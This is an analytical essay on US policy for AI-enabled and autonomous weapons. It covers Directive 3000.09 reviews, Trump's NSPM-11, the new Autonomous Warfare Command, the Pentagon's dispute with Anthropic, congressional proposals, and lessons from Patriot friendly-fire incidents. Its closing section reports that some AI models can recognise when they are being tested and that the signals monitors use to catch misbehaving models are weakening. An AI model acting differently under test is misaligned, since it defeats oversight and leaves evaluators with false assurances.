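In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The department may have built nothing that the directive covered, or programme managers may have kept a person in charge of target selection to avoid the review. In the second case, the directive would have had some effect even though no one applied it.

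Another possible explanation is that some managers never asked whether they needed a review. Scharre points out that the old acquisition process had no step requiring them to ask, and that people did not know where to take the question. The 2023 version of the directive required the department to make programmes document why a weapon was exempt, both before development and before fielding. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

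After the reissue, the Pentagon stopped disclosing even that much. Its spokespeople told DefenseScoop in 2023 that they could not discuss the review of any particular weapon, although a senior official said the department had begun using the new process. Secrecy about a weapon's capabilities is normal, but the department had earlier been willing to say that the number of reviews was zero, so it is harder to see why that number now needs to be secret.

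Congress responded by requiring the department to report to it. One law required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days. Another, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, required annual reports from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029. These must list the weapons that officials have approved, excused from review, rejected or not yet decided on. A third, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, required the department to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it would last. It also added legal reviews to the annual reports.

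These laws let Congress find out whether the process operates in practice. The public may not be able to, because the reports go to committees and can have classified annexes. According to Just Security, as of July 2026 nothing published indicated that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon had not directly denied it. The laws also leave the substance of the directive to the executive branch, which can change it. President Donald Trump ordered changes in June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

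### Reviewing software that keeps changing

The directive's two approvals suit a weapon that changes little after it enters service, but machine-learning software can change much faster. Wood and Hamilton argue that a model in the field benefits from retraining on new data from the war, but that testing one version can take longer than producing the next. Small changes in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so reviewers cannot assume that a new version will behave like the last.

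Suppose a supplier retrains a target-recognition model every two weeks, and testing and review take eight. A team that reviews one version at a time would finish each review four versions behind, and would clear six or seven of a year's 26 versions. Troops would have to use an old model, use an untested one, or rely on someone's judgement that the latest change was too small to matter. The 2023 directive leaves room for that judgement, because it requires a new senior review only when a change is substantial enough to take the weapon outside its earlier approval.

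Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when a weapon is nearly ready. They reject cutting legal checks to save time. An adviser could point out a problem before engineers had built several more versions on top of it. The same evidence could serve the legal review, the senior review and the testers.

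The case for early legal advice is strong. The Pump Court Chambers article, whose writer watched weapons arrive in military units for 20 years, describes some with problems that went unnoticed because nobody had asked the legal questions while the design was still cheap to change. The writer now works on fixing this and so has a professional interest in the answer, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. It is already partly reflected in the directive, which requires a preliminary legal review before development.

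It is less clear that advisers would solve the problem of speed. They could prevent wasted work and make sure engineers collected the right data, which might shorten each review, but they could not make a field trial run faster. Wood and Hamilton say that bureaucratic reform cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing these systems quickly, and this also applies to their own proposal.

Their plan also creates a conflict of interest. The advisers would work "at a company's discretion", so a company could ask for help where it expected to benefit and keep an adviser away from an awkward test result. Advisers who had spent two years with the engineers might find it hard to conclude that the product should fail, especially if they hoped to work for the company later. If they also took part in the final review, they would be judging their own advice.

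The Predator's history is another reason to be cautious about relying on optional advice. Its developers left many faults uncorrected after testers reported them, but they needed a ruling from arms control lawyers before they could arm a complete aircraft.

The 2023 directive offers some protection by requiring everyone in the working group that supports the senior review to be a government employee or on active duty. This rule would exclude a company's lawyer, but not a government lawyer returning from two years at the company.

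Reviewers who never leave the government face pressure too. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates such equipment. Completed legal reviews would go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The order keeps the reviews but gives officials a reason to worry about causing delays, and as reported, it does not require a similar record of approvals given too soon.

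Wood and Hamilton's proposal would be safer if the government paid the advisers, barred them from the final review of anything they had worked on, and gave the final reviewers a record of the advice the company had rejected. The record would matter most, because companies would take a greater risk by ignoring a warning. But it would also remove some of the discretion that might persuade companies to let the advisers in.

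## AI-enabled and autonomous weapons from 2023 to December 2026

The Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within about two years, seven months after it revised Directive 3000.09. By December 2026 the department was preparing a four-star command for autonomous warfare, and President Trump had ordered another revision of the directive. The deadline for that revision passed in early September, but three months later no new version was public. Congress was still working on bills that would write much of the existing review into law. The military had reportedly used AI software to help people choose targets in the war with Iran, a use the directive barely covers.

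### From Replicator to a four-star command

The Pentagon wanted its Replicator programme to deliver thousands of fairly cheap AI-enabled vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme faced immense technological and personnel challenges.

Staffing is one reason such a programme leads towards autonomy. The Air Force had struggled to find enough pilots for a few dozen Predator and Reaper patrols. A force of several thousand vehicles is practical only if one person can supervise many of them, or if the vehicles can operate on their own for part of a mission.

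By mid-2026 several bodies shared responsibility for these machines. A Defense Autonomous Warfare Group worked under US Special Operations Command, a joint task force coordinated counter-drone weapons, and the services ran their own programmes. Around the start of July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to Lauren Williams's *Under new management* (2026).

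Hegseth went much further on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. The command would have "service-like authorities" and "fuse procurement with operations at scale", as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The services normally recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands take those forces to war. A command with service-like powers does some of both, as Special Operations Command already does.

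The Project Agincourt team has a year to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its chief executive, Owen West, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has led the development of unmanned systems. The team is supposed to test a way of buying equipment that links operators directly with entrepreneurs and moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

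In a one-page memo on 30 November, West and Strasiser wrote that they want the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) described the memo in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but they wrote that without a law the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The department apparently intends to build as much of the command as it can whether or not Congress acts.

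Congress may well agree. In June, more than three months before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command. It would handle joint training, doctrine and the use of these systems in operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Association says the text requires the command, but the committee says it permits one.

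A single command could fix one of the oldest problems with drones, the lack of one office accountable for them. GAO asked for such an office in 2008, but the Pentagon refused, and the services went on writing separate manuals for similar aircraft. A four-star officer who controls purchases, training courses and manuals can delay a purchase until its manual is ready. But that officer would also be under pressure to deliver machines quickly, and might not want to wait.

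The public will find this build-up harder to follow than the earlier one, when GAO could count Predators and Ravens. A drone built for remote control can later gain the ability to choose targets through a software update, so a count of aircraft would not show how many are autonomous weapons.

### What Trump ordered in June 2026

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum on AI and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available to their staff without delay.

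The same text requires every AI system that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines a robust system as one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions, and a steerable system as one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards given objectives. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that attacked without human approval could meet that definition if a person was watching and could correct it in time.

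Trump attached deadlines to most of his orders, and Project Agincourt later added its own:

| Due | Task | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An updated Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 |
| 3 September 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex to the memorandum | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Purchasing rules that bring in the newest models quickly from several suppliers | NSPM-11 |
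| 3 October 2026 | A training curriculum on AI for national security staff | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing AI, submitted for White House review | NSPM-11 |
| 4 December 2026 | Direction to the services on career fields for robotics | Project Agincourt |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the new command's powers | Project Agincourt |
| 7 January 2027 | A nominee to lead the command | Project Agincourt |
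| 1 October 2027 | Initial operating capability for the command | Project Agincourt |

The one-sentence order to update Directive 3000.09 gives the defence secretary 90 days and calls for an update that takes account of fast-changing AI, respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's general policy. It does not mention the senior review, so the Pentagon could tighten the review, loosen it or leave it unchanged.

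Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, thought another update was already likely and made sense. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than Trump's language suggests, but adds that everything depends on what the new directive contains.

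As of early December 2026, no updated directive was public. The department may be late, or it may have finished a version and kept it internal. The law already requires it to report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days, so the defence committees should know of any change even if the public does not. The January 2023 version is presumably still the policy.

Trump also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. An annual review would have helped with the drone manuals, which went up to five years without a new edition, but it is still slow for software that a supplier might retrain every few weeks. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated six months after officials wrote it. Yearly revision gives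 each administration a regular chance to weaken the rules as well as improve them.

The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, are to produce the new testing methods. The president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director then review them. The National Security Agency breaks codes and protects government networks, so it is a sensible choice for testing whether an enemy could tamper with a model, but a less obvious one for testing whether a drone can tell a tank from a bus in heavy rain. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

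Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is fairly positive about the Trump administration's approach to AI testing. The Biden administration had relied on voluntary tests through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body. Nguyen writes that Trump's approach brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of the contract, requiring both speed and safeguards. But he warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The orders for speed can take effect at once, before the test range exists.

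### The argument for speed

The Trump administration thinks adopting AI slowly is dangerous. In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that delayed AI, left the government dependent on single suppliers and kept the best technology from troops. He argues that competitors meanwhile kept developing AI and autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. He says AI can protect American troops and allow precise operations that do less harm to civilians. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that demand for the technology is surging.

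Hegseth told his audience at Quantico that the lesson of the war in Ukraine was to build a system that can adapt as fast as possible, since no single type of drone wins wars. On this view, a perfectly tested drone is useless if it arrives after the enemy has changed its jammers. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026).

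West and Strasiser also want the new command to win "the cost exchange", the comparison between what an attacker spends on a weapon and what the defender spends to stop it. A cheap drone that makes the defender fire an expensive missile does some financial damage even if the missile hits. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour, though Vincent notes that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

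Much of this is right, especially on Ukraine. But "bureaucracy" covers steps that differ greatly in length and purpose. Officials could speed up budgeting and the validation of requirements, two of the slow steps GAO described in 2010, without dropping any tests or legal reviews. It therefore matters which steps they regard as unnecessary barriers, and Trump's memorandum does not list them.

Critics doubted the safeguards from the start. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC is a privacy group, so its complaint applies more to surveillance than to weapons.

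Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made the most detailed objection on weapons. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made a less common strategic argument. American forces overseas depend on other countries for permission to use their bases and airspace. If an autonomous weapon killed people in one of those countries, its government might withdraw that permission. An enemy that knew how to fool a hastily fielded weapon could therefore cause such an accident on purpose, and push American forces out of a region without attacking them.

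Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing civilian harm. By then the department had lost most of its civilian protection specialists. He wanted answers by 26 June. When he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, he had heard nothing. He told the outlet that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

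The basing argument is plausible and should appeal to people who care more about military power than restraint. But Gallego gives no example of an enemy trying it, and his letter is about what a revision might do, since Trump had not ordered anyone to cut tests.

Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The SWORDS episode supports him, since commanders did not trust the certified robot and left it behind sandbags. But commanders' interest in reliability protects their own troops better than it protects bystanders, who have no say in fielding a weapon. Horowitz does worry about the White House. He writes that holding humans accountable works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks, and he thinks the administration has spent 18 months showing that it does not accept limits on executive power.

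### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers weapons, so it does not apply to a program that searches intelligence and suggests what to attack. If a person then selects the target, the missile does not need senior review either. NOTUS reports that general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can search intelligence and suggest targets, and that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

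If that figure is right, the average was one attack every 86 seconds. Giving each target an hour of one officer's attention would require about 42 officers on duty at all times. The actual time spent on each target can't be calculated from this average, because planners had probably prepared and approved many of the targets long before the war. The phrase "a human in the loop" could describe someone who studied one target for a week or someone who quickly approved a long list.

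The strike on the school in Minab drew attention to this use of AI. Outdated data reportedly caused the strike, but this does not establish that software proposed the school as a target, because old data would also mislead a human analyst. Software could worsen the problem by copying the same wrong entry into many target lists before anybody noticed, or reduce it by comparing each entry with recent photographs. The effect depends on how the military builds and tests the software.

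The Pentagon's answer, a defence official told NOTUS, is that operators and their superiors, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not help the operator judge whether a recommendation is sound.

CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, along with new doctrine, tactics and training. Reviewers would then look at the part of the process where software now makes the most difference. But it would be hard to decide what to review, since a kill chain also includes maps, radios and weather forecasts, and senior officials cannot review all of them. A narrower rule might cover only software that names or ranks targets.

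People disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, so Just Security argues that the existing definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Senator Gallego's letter included AI targeting recommendations in its question about friendly fire, so at least one senator wants the Pentagon to consider those recommendations together with the weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers must let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic, which makes Claude, already had a contract that barred the Pentagon from using its model in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

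Anthropic refused to drop the limits. In February and March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems, and turned to other vendors. The Association called the department's actions against the company coercive and unprecedented. The dispute went to court and overlapped with the opening of the war in which the military was reportedly using Claude. That use was consistent with Anthropic's limits, which did not forbid helping people find targets.

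A supplier that accepts any lawful use of its product accepts its use in lethal autonomous weapons, because American policy allows such weapons if they pass whatever review the Pentagon requires at the time. Anthropic's contract was stricter than the government's rules.

Nguyen separates the dispute over who controls a system after the military has deployed it from the dispute over what the military may lawfully do with it. NSPM-11 settles the first in the government's favour. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within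 30 days.

The government has good reason to want this. No commander should have to wonder whether a supplier will switch off a system in the middle of a battle. The ban on unapproved changes also helps with safety, because without it a company could alter a model after testers had cleared it, leaving troops with an untested version. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need permission before fixing it, so the government will need people who can give that permission quickly.

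A contractual limit differs from a remote switch, however, because commanders know about it in advance and can plan around it. The words "prevent use of" might cover more than switches. Many AI models decline certain requests because of how their developers trained them, and an official could argue that such a refusal prevents use, though Trump's text does not settle the question.

The case for letting suppliers set limits is that they usually know best where their models fail. If a company says its model is not ready to choose targets, the Pentagon should at least ask why. But a supplier's limit is a weak check in practice, because the company's managers may change their minds and the limit ends when the customer goes elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Other suppliers then have a commercial reason to accept terms that the first one rejected.

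I think there is also a good democratic objection to letting a company decide how the military fights, but that does not mean the defence secretary should decide alone. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, at least on domestic surveillance. Horowitz asks how the United States gains by depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### What Congress has proposed

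Congress had already included nearly two dozen provisions on AI in its defence act for fiscal 2026, according to the research group LawAI. One created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI, and another required a standard way of assessing the models the department uses.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. Most of the text on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In return, the draft would require that:

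- human operators can supervise a system, intervene and stop it;
- a fail-safe lets them take manual control;
- controllers receive enough data to monitor what the system is doing;
- the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, checks that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

The draft would also turn the directive's existing review process into law. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, as Trump has just ordered Hegseth to do, but could not change a statute. If the bill passed before the new directive appeared, the directive might have to follow the old review process, which the Pentagon was supposed to be revising. Nguyen would instead have Congress adopt the revised rules once they exist. That would avoid a conflict, but it would also let the department write the terms of its own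 oversight.

According to the Association, the draft spells out its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, while NOTUS reports that the draft does not describe what human judgment would look like. Both have a point, because the list above describes features of a machine, such as a way to stop it, but does not specify how long a person must look at a target or how many weapons one person may supervise.

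The record of target choices may be the most useful item. The Uruzgan investigators could not check when the ground commander reported his plan, because the surviving log stopped too early. If software chose a target and kept no record of why, an investigator would have even less evidence.

The draft would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than some other Democratic proposals.

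The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, almost entirely along party lines (Chris Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). A draft from the House Armed Services Committee had sections on reporting AI incidents, deploying AI models rapidly and updating the policy for autonomous systems. The two chambers were thus interested in many of the same subjects but still had to agree on one text.

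They do not seem to have done so by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the Senate's own bill. None of the new requirements binds the Pentagon until a final act passes. Relations between the two sides were also poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements over the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior military leaders.

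Even if the Senate's text became law, the test office might struggle to carry it out. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds. The office would also have to test a new class of weapons, which is harder to evaluate than the Predator was because the software changes and the enemy tries to deceive it.

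According to PolicyRisk's unofficial summary of the Senate bill, the commander of the new robotics command would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, and could buy limited numbers of prototypes under contracts of up to $20 million. This testing role might be compatible with DOT&E's if the command ran the trials and DOT&E judged the results independently. If the command's own verdict were enough, the organisation that wanted a weapon would also decide whether it passed. The choice matters because the Air Force's testers and DOT&E disagreed about whether the Predator was effective.

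Hegseth did not wait for Congress before moving to speed up purchases of counter-drone weapons. He issued one directive in October and corrected guidance in November to shorten what Vincent calls the department's historically lengthy approval processes.

### Training, doctrine and accident reports

The Pentagon started work on training earlier than it did with drones. When Hegseth announced the new command, he also said each military department would phase in new job specialties for autonomous systems. Project Agincourt had until 4 December 2026, almost ten months before the command is due to begin operating, to tell the services what to do about career fields in robotics. The Air Force did not create a permanent career field for drone pilots until 2010, and in 2011 the Army still had none for the people who supported its robots.

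A career field gives people a path to follow, but the services still have to find instructors, write courses and give students somewhere to practise. Problems with all three held drone crews back after 2010. NSPM-11's curriculum is meant to teach staff across the national security agencies what current AI can and cannot do. That would help an officer decide how far to trust a list of suggested targets, but the officer would still need to practise with the actual system.

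Doctrine is harder to assess from outside. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal Pentagon documents, that the department had updated its doctrine on choosing targets and expected AI to play a larger part in future, according to a summary by the Russian outlet Life.ru. Life.ru went well beyond this in its headline, which claimed that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. If the summary is accurate, the Pentagon revised its written guidance after AI was already helping with targets in Iran, but did so within months.

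In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. It also said the department was buying new technology too slowly. The committee recommended nearly $92 billion more than the administration had requested for areas that included drones, munitions and readiness.

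American allies have a similar gap between principle and procedure. Britain's November 2024 policy calls for "appropriate human oversight". An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, compares the allied policies and offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine did not yet include any. Drone units in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars wrote their own reference sheets to fill the same gap.

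Accident investigation may need the biggest change. Because the military classifies accidents largely by cost, a programme that buys thousands of cheap drones could lose hundreds of them without any one accident reaching the damage threshold for Class A, the most serious category. Some of the most informative failures would cost nothing, such as a drone locking on to a friendly vehicle and being stopped in time by its supervisor.

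The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would cover cases like that one. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The repository would depend on operators being willing to report themselves, and they would probably submit few reports if commanders could use them to punish people. The Air Force's confidential safety boards, which work separately from its public crash inquiries, are one possible model. The repository would do little for public trust, however, if nobody outside the department could read it.

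## Does the drone record predict what will happen with military AI?

The case for expecting military AI to repeat the history of drones and ground robots has four steps:

1. In the 2000s, most of the checks on drones and robots arrived after the machines were in use.
2. They were late because of wartime demand, purchases outside the normal programmes, the lack of a crew at risk and divided responsibility.
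3. All of these conditions are present again.
4. AI makes a late check costlier than it was for drones.

Doctrine, law and oversight mostly did lag the fielding of military robots in the 2000s, although the Predator's arms control review and the safety certification of SWORDS came before use. The explanation for the delays is less well supported.

The best-known early statement of the worry is P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009), which argued, while both wars were still going on, that armed forces were adopting robots faster than they were working out the doctrine, law and ethics to go with them. Later writers have drawn on older automated weapons instead. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on the Army's Patriot missile system, and complained that people promoting new kinds of automation ignore the lessons of the old kinds.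 In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argued that military AI, because it will be software, can inherit the problems of earlier military software. In War on the Rocks (2025), two former directors of the Pentagon's test office warned against fielding software-based systems without rigorous testing.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a good test of the explanation because it was used in the same war as the drones, but the Army had acquired it in the ordinary, slow way. Its radar finds aircraft and missiles, and soldiers in a control station supervise the launchers. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

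According to Hawley, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated much lower, among many friendly aircraft, where a wrong identification was far more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to manage each shot, so crews switched it on. The Army was very pleased with the results.

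On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

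Commanders had tried to prevent another accident by keeping the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

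The Defense Science Board (2005) still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three incidents in 12, presumably including the F-16, which the Patriot battery never fired at.

Most of the causes proposed for the drone lag do not fit. Patriot had been in service for 19 years, so nobody had rushed it to Iraq unfinished. It had soldiers at the controls, whom a missed missile could kill. The war explains why the batteries were operating among 41,000 allied sorties, but the main faults were known in peacetime:

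- The radio system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
- Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct this or include it in operator training, according to a passage by Paul Scharre that Ding quotes.
- For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).
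- Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army then cut the training and experience of its crews. A warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

The British inquiry also pointed to decisions made long before the shot. According to FlightGlobal (2004), it named the criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors, along with a suspected power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment.

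Divided responsibility does fit the Patriot case. The Army owned the batteries, but crews also depended on information from Air Force radar aircraft and Navy ships. The Defense Science Board found that the links between them were poor, so a battery could be "very much alone".

### Faults that slow programmes build in

Ding offers a different explanation for accidents like these. Military software programmes have usually followed a "waterfall" process: officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, testers try it, and the troops receive it. Operators mostly comment near the end, when changing the basic design would cost too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions affecting safety came at the earliest stage, when planners develop the concept.

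The clearest example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project who had served in combat on ships with similar equipment, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but failed to get it. The Navy's 153-page report on the shooting refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed the system.

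For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. An Air Force team had developed it through repeated trials with its users. When the number of flights overloaded it, the team fixed it within 12 hours, with users telling them what they needed. Ding is careful not to claim too much from this case, which was a single operation where the likely result of a failure was an aircraft landing somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

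Ding's study also has a selection problem. It compares three accidents with one success rather than accident rates across many programmes, so it cannot show how much safer one method is. The Predator also complicates the theory, because its developers got early feedback but ignored much of it, and such feedback helps only if somebody has to act on it.

Urgent buying probably made the delays worse, but the Patriot shows that known faults and weak training can persist for years without urgent buying. Sending AI weapons through the normal acquisition process would therefore not be enough to prevent the same problems.

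### Are the same conditions present?

Most of the conditions that let drones outpace doctrine, law and oversight are present again for military AI. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, Pentagon leaders are trying to buy autonomous weapons faster, and many of these weapons carry no crew. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's June memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first" to adoption first. According to the article, the memorandum kept its predecessor's language on human accountability but dropped the earlier layers of review before deployment.

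Responsibility may become less divided once the Autonomous Warfare Command exists. Work on career fields for operators has also begun earlier than it did for drones.

The Patriot and Predator cases also raise the question of whether anyone must correct the faults that users and testers find. The new command is supposed to connect operators directly with the people who build their equipment, and Ding's evidence suggests that this would help. But Ding also cites a Software Engineering Institute assessment that found a large gap between the Pentagon's enthusiasm for such methods and its use of them. If the proposed cut to the independent test office goes through, the new command may get more feedback from its operators but less from outside.

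### Would late checks cost more with AI?

There are several reasons why they might, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The best-supported prediction is that operators will trust the software too much. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Hawley says that both crews that shot down friendly aircraft did what they had been trained to do. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

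At Uruzgan and Kabul, people misread drone video without any software recommending an interpretation, so this kind of error does not depend on AI. A software recommendation might correct a crew's false belief or reinforce it. Late training does more harm with a system like Patriot, because the operator's main job is to recognise the machine's mistakes.

Another reason is that software can change after its review. Drone crews found new uses for aircraft that stayed much the same, but retraining an AI model can change how the weapon itself behaves. Wood and Hamilton note that Ukraine adapts software and tactics in days, which few review processes could match.

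The danger of untested updates does not mean that commanders should freeze the software, because a tested update that arrives late can also be dangerous. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the battery's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a fix, but it arrived late because they had not treated it as a priority. They doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

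Ten drones running the same AI model could also all misread a scene in the same way, whereas ten human crews would probably make somewhat different mistakes. An enemy who learned how to fool one drone could fool the rest, which would make it easier to arrange the deliberate accidents that Gallego fears.

The Patriot figures show that even rare errors matter at scale. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy on one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets over 41,000 sorties, compared with the nine real missiles that Iraq fired at defended areas. Engineers can correct all identical copies of a system with one update, but somebody has to notice the error first, so good accident investigation would matter more than it did for drones.

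### When the system can recognise a test

The newest problem is that some AI models can detect when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The research report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected. Both publications cover general-purpose models that carry out long tasks by themselves, not weapons.

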